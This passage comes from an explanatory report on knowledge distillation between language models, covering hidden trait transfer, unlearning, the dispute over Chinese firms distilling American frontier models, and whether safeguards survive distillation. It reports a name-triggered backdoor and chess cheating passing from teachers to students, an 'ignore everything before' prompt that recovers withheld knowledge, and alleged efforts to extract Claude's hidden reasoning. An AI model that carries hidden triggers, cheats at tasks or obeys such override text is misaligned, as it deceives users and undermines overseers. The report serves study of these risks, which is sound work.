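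In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and trains on the teacher's probabilities for each word. Identical models had no consistent advantage over different ones in this setting, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was not fully hidden, however, because the teacher's probabilities covered words like "bear" even when no animal appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of animals from the loss, transfer from a 160-million-weight Pythia model to a 410-million-weight one almost disappeared. Transfer between identical models fell sharply, but some remained.

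### A skill without examples

An animal preference is a small change in behaviour that a prompt can also produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill could pass the same way. They created a small neural network with random weights that turned four numbers into four others, a function no language model could have seen in pre-training. They then trained Qwen3.6 35B to predict the network's outputs from 50,000 examples.

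The trained model then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests. A filter removed any text that contained digits or words from the task. A student that started from the same base model trained on the remaining text, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position.

| Model | Variation in the correct outputs explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
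| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best straight-line formula, fitted to real examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text alone | 0.00 |

A model that always gave the average output would score 0. The first student beat the straight-line formula, so it had learned something about the more complicated part of the function from text about other things. The student that trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. Each of its answers was four whole numbers, compared with 0.1% of the untrained model's.

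A skill that the student already had in a weaker form passed more easily. The base model counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time, and the best-suited teacher did so 95.2% of the time. A student trained on 11,000 of this teacher's answers to unrelated requests reached 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap. No system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried raised the base model above 29.8%. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after the same kind of training, and its control scored 9.3%. Direct training on letter counting raised the Nemotron model to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

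More harmful behaviour can also pass this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. Another teacher cheated at a chess game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. The French backdoor also passed to students trained only on the teacher's text, but this took 4.5 million lists, compared with 90,000 when students had access to the teacher's probabilities.

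These are laboratory results, and Dubiński and colleagues present them as proof that such transfer can happen. Several depended on unusual choices, such as training only the attention layers. In ordinary distillation, the training text demonstrates the skills, so they can transfer without a hidden channel. Qwen and Llama students acquired much of DeepSeek R1's maths ability through distillation, though their weights were quite different from R1's.

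### Copying the errors

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tested whether students come to agree with their teachers mainly where the teachers are right, as they would if distillation transferred only what makes a teacher good. The tests covered more than 4,000 small models for images, sound and text. In most of the experiments, the student had the same architecture and random starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle have become an exact copy.

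The study compared each student with two controls. One trained on the data without a teacher, and the other trained with a fake teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability, so distillation passed on no information. The main measure was how often each student's top answer matched the real teacher's.

The largest effect was in a small language model that predicted Shakespeare's text letter by letter. Distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 points over the best control, and its agreement with the right ones by just over 2. A similar imbalance appeared in images and sound wherever students copied their teachers substantially, and it grew as the loss gave more weight to the teacher. The loss may be the cause, because it pushes the student to give some probability to a wrong answer wherever the teacher does.

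Part of the imbalance is probably arithmetic. A student trained without the teacher already gets most of the same easy predictions right, so copying the teacher can add little agreement on correct answers. There are many ways to be wrong, so separately trained models agree less often on errors, and copying the teacher can raise that agreement more. The result shows that students copy errors, but not that training favours errors over correct answers of equal difficulty.

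In a second experiment, the team trained a teacher on a version of the text with every "the" changed to "tha". Its students trained on the normal text, with the teacher's probabilities mixed into the loss.

| Model | Wrote "tha" | Wrote "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student with no teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, half of the loss from the teacher | 199 | 583 |
| Student, 90% of the loss from the teacher | 436 | 344 |

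The student trained without a teacher presumably wrote "tha" because words such as "that" begin with it. When most of the loss came from the teacher, the student copied the error almost completely, although its training text contained the right spelling.

Distillation sometimes improves a student without transferring much. In an image test with 200 classes, students scored 64.0% without a teacher, at best 64.4% with distillation, and at best 65.7% with the fake teacher. The fake teacher helps by discouraging overconfidence, and a real teacher may help partly for the same reason. For the language model, however, distillation gave the best accuracy, 58.3%, compared with 57.8% with the fake teacher and 57.4% without a teacher.

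Students also match their teachers less closely than the word "copy" suggests. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that a student often disagreed with its teacher on many inputs even when it had the capacity to match the teacher exactly, and that a closer match did not always make a better student. Mason-Williams and colleagues' Shakespeare students had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, but even those that relied most on the teacher gave a different top prediction from it for 18.2% of the letters, compared with 24.6% for models trained without a teacher.

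### Abilities the teacher does not show

Distillation can also leave abilities behind. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model through unlearning, which is further training that suppresses a particular ability. The suppression is usually shallow, and a few steps of fine-tuning on the forgotten subject bring the ability back.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether perfect suppression would solve the problem. They pre-trained a 100-million-weight model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. The English-only model represented ideal unlearning, since it had never learned Korean. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other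 from random weights.

Both students came to match the English-only model almost exactly, so ordinary tests of their outputs would have shown them to be equally poor at Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, using several learning rates and keeping the fastest result at each point. The student that had once been bilingual relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division.

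Two models with the same outputs can therefore differ in what they are ready to learn. Training the bilingual model to match the English-only one probably changed it only slightly, enough to keep its knowledge of Korean from affecting its answers, and left most of that knowledge in the weights. The other student started with no knowledge of Korean and learned none from the teacher's outputs. Researchers sample a model many times to tell new abilities from old ones, but that check would have missed this difference because neither student showed any Korean.

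Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with realistic ones. They applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and the arithmetic model, and distilled each result into a student with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. The distillation data included Korean text, but the student was always trained to match the teacher's suppressed response to it.

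The result depends on how well the teacher hides the ability. One unlearning method left its arithmetic teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while a better method left it with 80% and 1.3%. The first teacher's student was less resistant to relearning. If the teacher still shows some of the ability, the student can learn it from the teacher's outputs.

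This also fits the results on subliminal learning. A suppressed model's answers may contain faint traces of the knowledge it retains, as the number lists contained traces of a preference for cats, but a student with random weights would be unlikely to pick them up.

Training a student from random weights costs almost as much as pre-training, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper method that only damages the suppressed model:

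starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Distillation from the undamaged model then repairs the student. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both equal to 1 the student starts from random weights. Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning but took more compute. At its strongest, the method produced a student that resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

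The method did worse on a more realistic test, which used a 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model and questions about biological and cyber weapons. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training.

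*DUET* (2026) tested whether a prompt could recover withheld knowledge about Harry Potter. A model scored 39.99 on questions about the subject, but only 4.52 when its prompt began with an instruction to withhold the knowledge. Adding an instruction to ignore everything before it brought the score back to 37.62. A student distilled from the instructed model scored 5.98, and 7.27 with the added instruction, because it had no earlier instruction to ignore. But a prompt is a much weaker attack than fine-tuning, and the bilingual student that matched its teacher perfectly would probably have passed this test too.

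## What distillation from frontier models has achieved

Competition between AI companies has tested distillation on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. American developers and US agencies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones. Meanwhile, the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier while using a fraction of the computing power. Distillation may explain much of this, but nobody can compare the Chinese models with otherwise identical ones trained without the American output.

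Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that the disputed method is training a student model on the teacher's text. The teacher and the student have different base models, so hidden traits are less likely to pass between them.

### What the accusers report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Anthropic later wrote to two US senators that Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, was responsible for another 28.8 million between April and June, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

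An exchange can be one line or a long coding session, so the number of tokens matters more than the number of exchanges. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from an AI research group, suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The last column of the table applies that average to the other developers, so its figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The information on which skills Alibaba targeted comes from SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by a US think tank.

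| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | 1 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 220 billion |

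These amounts are large for fine-tuning but tiny for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, so MiniMax may have had 25 times that many. The pre-training run for Nemotron 3 Super used 250 times MiniMax's estimated total. The followers' broad knowledge therefore almost certainly came from their own pre-training, and any large effect of Claude's text must have come later, when the models learned to reason, write code and use tools.

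Anthropic says DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides a reward for RL, and others to have it write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. R1's students also learned from written-out reasoning.

The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, lists the six companies named as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have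 taken billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports allegations that DeepSeek used output from American models to make training data for R1, which would undermine its claim to have built the model with very little compute. It also reports allegations that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

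China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Reuters found in its own review that Chinese developers were training smaller systems on the output of American models, but News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) notes that it is still uncertain how common this is and how much it matters.

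The accusers have much better evidence of how much text the followers collected than of how much it helped them. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own service, and it says it traced some of them to particular researchers. It can't observe how the companies used the text, and it publishes no estimate of how many points any model gained. It still concludes that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses that conclusion to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. The claim may be true, but the exchange counts don't establish it.

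### How much compute a teacher saves

Epoch AI asks how a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. A poorer company could invent better methods, but richer ones can afford more experiments and probably have the best researchers. It could also copy its rivals' methods, but they can copy its methods too. Training on a stronger model's output, however, helps the follower much more than the leader.

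The essay supports its estimate of the saving with three comparisons. First, without distillation, a model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match R1's Qwen2.5 students on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. Second, Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth of the tokens. Third, OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models that taught them, but people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

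From these, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. With a fourfold saving, a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute would still have the equivalent of only 40% of the leader's compute.

All three comparisons probably overstate how much a student gains from a rival's text. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models had no reasoning training, and in DeepSeek's own experiment RL alone brought the 32-billion-weight base model to nearly the same MATH-500 score as distillation did. Most of the apparent saving on maths therefore came from reasoning training, whether by RL or distillation. Olmo 3's training included many other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI had full access to its own large models when it made the small ones, while outsiders have only the text. The mini models also do worse on tests of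 factual recall, which fits the idea that a student picks up skills more easily than knowledge.

The essay gives further reasons for doubt. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, leading companies can withhold their best models, and a follower still has to build its own RL environments. However, a company that cares about only a few skills could save much more than several-fold.

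A separate Epoch AI data set shows why a follower's efficiency can't simply be attributed to its teacher. It lists estimated training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
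| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. This looks like a result of distillation, but differences in method and data can evidently produce nearly as large a gap in efficiency. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, and it had no clearly stronger rival to learn from. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the index's margins of error are wider than two points, so only the rough sizes of these gaps are meaningful.

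The two models in the middle of the table, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, used almost the same compute and appeared within two weeks of each other, but Qwen3 scored five points higher. OpenAI could have trained gpt-oss on as much output from its best models as it liked, so if a strong teacher were the main thing a small model needed, gpt-oss should have done at least as well. This single comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as good as its paid ones.

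### Why the effect may be shrinking

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks that distillation matters less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he places it at one stage of training, when developers fine-tune a base model on about a million prompts with high-quality answers to get it reasoning usefully. They then generate more data, filter it and run a great deal of RL. As the RL gets stronger, the first stage accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

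Suppose, as an invented example, that fine-tuning on a teacher's text raises a model's score from 20 to 50, and a short RL run then raises it to 60. Distillation supplied 30 of the 40 points gained, or 75%. If RL takes a later model from the same 50 to 90, distillation's share falls to 43%, although it still supplied 30 points. How much the follower needed the teacher depends on where RL would have ended up without that head start. If RL would have reached 90 anyway, the teacher's text saved only time and compute, but if it would have stalled at 60, the text was essential to reaching 90.

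DeepSeek's experiment in early 2025 looked more like the second case, since the model trained with RL alone scored far below the distilled version on AIME. RL has grown a lot since then, and Lambert doesn't measure how well a modern RL run would do without starting from a distilled model.

He also doubts that followers need the very best teacher. The leading open projects that fine-tune on reasoning text have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models, and an unexpected, smaller model is often a better teacher. Similarly, Lu and Liu found that the largest teachers didn't always produce the best students in pre-training. He thinks distillation from frontier models should help most when a follower enters a subject where American companies are far ahead, such as the research-level physics tested in the CritPt benchmark.

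*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that synthetic data from frontier models is a sample-efficient way to start a model reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. It also strongly disagrees with the view that losing access to American models would stop or substantially slow that progress.

Hidden reasoning may also have made frontier models less useful as teachers. Lambert thinks fine-tuning data is very hard to use without the reasoning tokens. His Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning traces for fear of distillation. Labs that want to train on the reasoning then have to get the model to reveal it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly tried to do with Claude.

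The two sides disagree most directly about Kimi K3. The US accuses Moonshot of training it on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data, for both fine-tuning and RL. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it, and that Chinese developers can't afford to use such a model as a teacher during RL. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

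Thirty-seven days is too short for a large pre-training run but long enough for some fine-tuning. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a lab can switch to a new model quickly. But if Lambert is right that fine-tuning only begins a long process, Fable 5 was released too late to affect most of that process. Moonshot could have collected the data but gained little from it, in which case both accounts would be largely true.

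Lambert's point about DeepSeek is weaker. He discounts the company's use of Claude for RL because it involved very few samples, but small samples can matter a great deal at the start of reasoning training, as Hu and colleagues showed with 920 of R1's solutions. The small number does suggest that the data is easy to replace, because a thousand good solutions could come from many models.

### The case that distillation matters greatly

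tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. Home-grown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models in doing the work. They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on its teachers would slow down too, while one with mostly home-grown ability would catch up.

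They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" in relation to how fixable it is. This is partly a claim about policy, since distillation could supply less capability than smuggled chips and still deserve attention if it were easier to stop.

CNAS (2026), another American think tank, likewise treats distillation as one of three ways around a shortage of compute, alongside espionage and efforts to obtain more computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in AI compute at about nine to one. It is reasonable to infer that something is making up for this gap, but distillation, smuggled chips, published research and good engineering would all affect benchmark scores in the same way.

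SCSP infers the importance of distillation from its scale and the skills it targets, and admits that benchmark data can't separate progress due to distillation from progress Chinese labs made on their own. Its chart shows that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened to about 9 by November 2025, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to these changes.

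The advisory dates the extraction to late 2024 or earlier, so much of the narrowing probably came before the documented campaigns. The gap widened while they were under way. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main reason China narrowed the gap, because the gap might have widened much more without distillation, and earlier distillation may have gone undetected.

### How far behind the open models are

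Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from the companies accused of distilling frontier models. How far these models lag behind the best closed models is the nearest thing to a measure of what distillation has achieved.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* measures the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It takes the best open model available that day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. The method counts a statistical tie as catching up, which shortens the lag.

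*How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead compares when closed and open models first passed the same scores on each of 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024, and R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a third measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

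| What the test measures | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | May 2026 | 4–6 |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Eight private benchmarks | May 2026 | 8–10 |

The cyber figure is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The measures also show different trends. Measured by the thresholds, the lag was shortest around R1 and has grown since. Measured by the Artificial Analysis index, it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3, weeks before R1, and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months.

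The difference between results on public and private benchmarks could be a sign of narrow transfer. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark. If a follower collects a teacher's answers to similar questions, its student should improve more on those benchmarks than on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues saw this in the laboratory, where students of teachers from another model family improved mainly on the kind of question used in the distillation. 4o4-ai's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarises a post in which Lambert calls open models "very far behind" on two tests of unfamiliar problems, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

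But much the same pattern would appear without distillation. Developers can train towards a public benchmark with their own data, or fail to remove its questions from their pre-training text. The LessWrong post suggests some mixture of the two. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* raises the possibility that Chinese models generalise less well to unseen tasks. Developers of closed models also have more business customers and so more varied data from real use, which would help them on unfamiliar problems whether or not their rivals distilled.

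Some of the difference may come from the measurements themselves:

- People who run private benchmarks on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. Some hosts run the models slightly wrong, which lowers the scores.
- OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, and closed developers receive ARC-AGI questions through their own services. Any leak would raise the closed models' scores.
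- On Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, every score that put an open model past a threshold came from the developer or another public source instead of the official test, which may have shortened the public lag.
- All three benchmarks in the post's reasoning category are private. Open models may therefore be further behind on reasoning, and not on private tests as such.

The last of these is the hardest to correct for, because comparing public and private tests of the same skill would require benchmarks that don't exist yet.

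The White House made the narrow-transfer argument in an April 2026 memo, saying that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and points to the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Later work supports him on the practical value of these models. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A model that had only learned to look good on tests couldn't do that, though GLM 5.3 could still have learned the skill from a teacher.

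### What would isolate the effect

A clean experiment would start with several copies of one base model and give them identical post-training, except for the source of the examples that start them reasoning. One copy would get text from a frontier model, another would get text from an open model, and a third would get its own answers, filtered to keep the best. All would then get the same amount of RL, since an early lead may disappear by the end, and be tested on questions that have never been public. Repeating each run several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

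Suppose the copy that taught itself scored 70, the student of the open model 78 and the student of the frontier model 80. Distilling from the frontier model would then add ten points over self-teaching, but only two over distilling from the open model. Much of the public argument conflates these two gains. The agencies could be right that distillation is central to how Chinese companies build models, and Lambert could also be right that cutting off Claude would do those companies little harm.

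Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, come close to running this comparison. Their company, CTGT, trained an American open model on financial reasoning, using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. The student improved, but a version trained on its own output reached the same score, so the gain came from the training rather than from the more advanced teacher. The test covered one narrow subject, was run by a company that sells models of this kind, and did not use a frontier model as the teacher.

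An open teacher isn't a perfect control either. If the accusation about R1 is true, some of what R1 taught its students came from American models, and a Chinese developer that switched from Claude to R1 would still be using American output indirectly. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models.

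A sudden loss of access to frontier models would be the next best thing to an experiment. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation both weighing on their developers. If the lag grows, the two causes will be hard to separate because they are acting together, but they might leave different patterns. A shortage of chips should slow progress in every subject, while the loss of teacher models should hurt most where American companies have just opened a lead, because Lambert expects frontier text to be most useful there.

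### Whether safeguards transfer too

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain these safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them. The Frontier Model Forum makes a more cautious claim, that distillers can replicate capabilities without necessarily replicating the safety measures. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

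Anthropic gives no measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. If the prompts are all about coding and tool use, the teacher almost never refuses, so the student has almost no refusals to imitate. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and training on the answers can't copy those.

The CTGT study comes closest to measuring this, though it tested censorship rather than safety training. Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 76 pairs of questions, each matching a question sensitive in China with a similar one that wasn't. Four judges rated its answers to the sensitive questions 45 points more censored than its answers to the others. The students it taught improved at finance, but every one stayed at the censorship level of the American model it had started from.

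That supports Anthropic's prediction in one respect, because the students learned a skill from the teacher but not its trained restriction. It doesn't show that a distilled model will be unsafe. The students kept the behaviour they had before distillation, so a student with good safeguards might keep those too, though the study doesn't show whether it would. A direct test would give the same dangerous requests to the teacher, and to the student before and after distillation.

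Restrictions can transfer when the developer wants them to. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. The restriction was in the training text, so a student model could learn it like any other skill.

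## Whether capability comes from data, architecture or training

Student models have learned skills, styles and even censorship from text alone, so data is the obvious first answer to where a model's abilities come from.

### The case for data

In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023), James Betker, who trained generative models at OpenAI, argued that a model's behaviour depends only on its dataset. Based on his own training runs, he wrote that almost any model with enough weights and training time ends up at the same point when trained on the same dataset. For example, large image generators built from convolutions, which slide small filters across a picture, produced the same images as generators built from transformers. He concluded that names such as ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

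The post gives no measurements, but several results agree with it. Qwen and Llama students both learned much of R1's maths ability from text R1 wrote, though their architectures differ from R1's. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison between two Qwen models with the same architecture and 32 billion weights each, fine-tuned on the same 817 worked maths problems. The later model, Qwen2.5, had much better pre-training data, especially for maths and code.

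| Model after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Better data probably explains most of this difference, though the two versions may also have differed in how long they trained and in their post-training.

### What a design adds

Betker's claim applies only if the model has enough weights and trains for long enough. It is also about how well a model reproduces its dataset, whereas a capability, in the sense used here, has to work on examples the model wasn't trained on.

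Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, trained two kinds of network on the same images of handwritten digits, then tested both on resized or shifted digits. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same filters at every position, so if it can recognise a 7 in the middle, it can also recognise one in the corner. The table gives average accuracy over four runs. Its last two rows are for MLPs trained on a teacher network's probabilities for the ordinary digits.

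| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| MLP | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
| MLP with an MLP teacher | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| MLP with a CNN teacher | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |

The CNN and the MLP perform almost equally well on ordinary digits, much as Betker would predict, but they are 61 points apart on shifted digits. Although an MLP would probably learn to handle shifted digits if its training set contained enough of them, the CNN's design substituted for a great many of those examples.

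Two language models can fit the same text about equally well and still learn different things about grammar. Abnar and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The models had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where a nearby noun points to the wrong answer. A small transformer predicted text better overall than an LSTM (perplexity 55.3 against 56.7, where lower is better) but was worse at choosing the verb (92.6% against 94.0%, with sentences containing few and many distracting nouns counted equally).

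A student model's size also affects its capability, as the results of R1's students on hard maths show. Song and Zheng point out that distilling for longer changes which teacher suits a student best, so some apparent limits of size are due to too little training.

### Moving an ability into another design

Architecture is not the only source of an ability, because a teacher can pass some of it to a student with a different architecture. In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, distillation from a CNN closed 65% of an MLP student's gap to its teacher on resized digits and 23% on shifted ones, although the student trained only on ordinary digits. An MLP teacher helped far less, so the gain didn't come from soft labels in general. The CNN's probabilities must have carried some information about how it generalises. The student's weights could represent a better solution than the one it found by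 training on the true labels.

The student's design still made a difference. In one version of the verb test, the networks only had to classify the verb as singular or plural. With an LSTM teacher, an ordinary transformer closed about a quarter of the gap on this version. A transformer that could use only earlier words closed about 60%, and one that also reused the same layer repeatedly closed about 70%. These last two students had started closer to the LSTM in both design and score.

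In 2021, Touvron and colleagues trained an image transformer called DeiT and found that it learned more from a convolutional teacher than from a transformer teacher. Earlier image transformers had needed enormous datasets to compete with convolutional networks, but DeiT did well with the standard ImageNet dataset.

Recent work tries to replace the attention layers in trained language models. When a transformer processes a token, these layers compare it with every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, a newer design, keeps a running state of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length. Simple distillation from transformers into Mamba models had lost much of the teacher's performance. Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, kept more of it by distilling through an intermediate design.

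Attention gives each earlier token a weight that depends on e^(q·k), where q is a list of numbers for the current token and k is one for the earlier token. The output is a weighted sum of further lists, v, one for each earlier token. In the first stage, a small network φ learns to approximate the weights:

e^(q·k) ≈ φ(q)·φ(k)

sum of (φ(q)·φ(k)) × v = φ(q) · (sum of φ(k) × v)

The sum in the last bracket doesn't depend on the current token, so a program can keep it as a running total instead of looking back each time. Mamba also keeps a running total, but lets old content fade:

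new state = decay × old state + new content

If the decay is 1, nothing fades and the two designs match. The second stage therefore copies the first stage's weights into a Mamba-like layer with the decay set to 1, then continues training the whole model.

At one billion weights, the converted model had a perplexity of 14.01, against 13.86 for the original Pythia transformer. It performed nearly as well on most other tasks but worse on some that depend on recalling details from earlier in the text. A design with a fixed-size state would be expected to do worse on those tasks because it can't store everything.

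This is weaker evidence of transfer than the digit experiment, because the student started with much of the teacher's knowledge. Moudgil and colleagues replaced the attention and left the rest of each layer as it was in the teacher.

### What a training process can find

The strongest argument that capability comes from training is that RL can produce solutions that no existing text contains. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The original solutions existed only as pictures on old websites. The researchers invented a programming syntax for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pre-training.

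In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape containing a particular sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of the 100 test puzzles, so its average chance of success was very probably below 0.03%.

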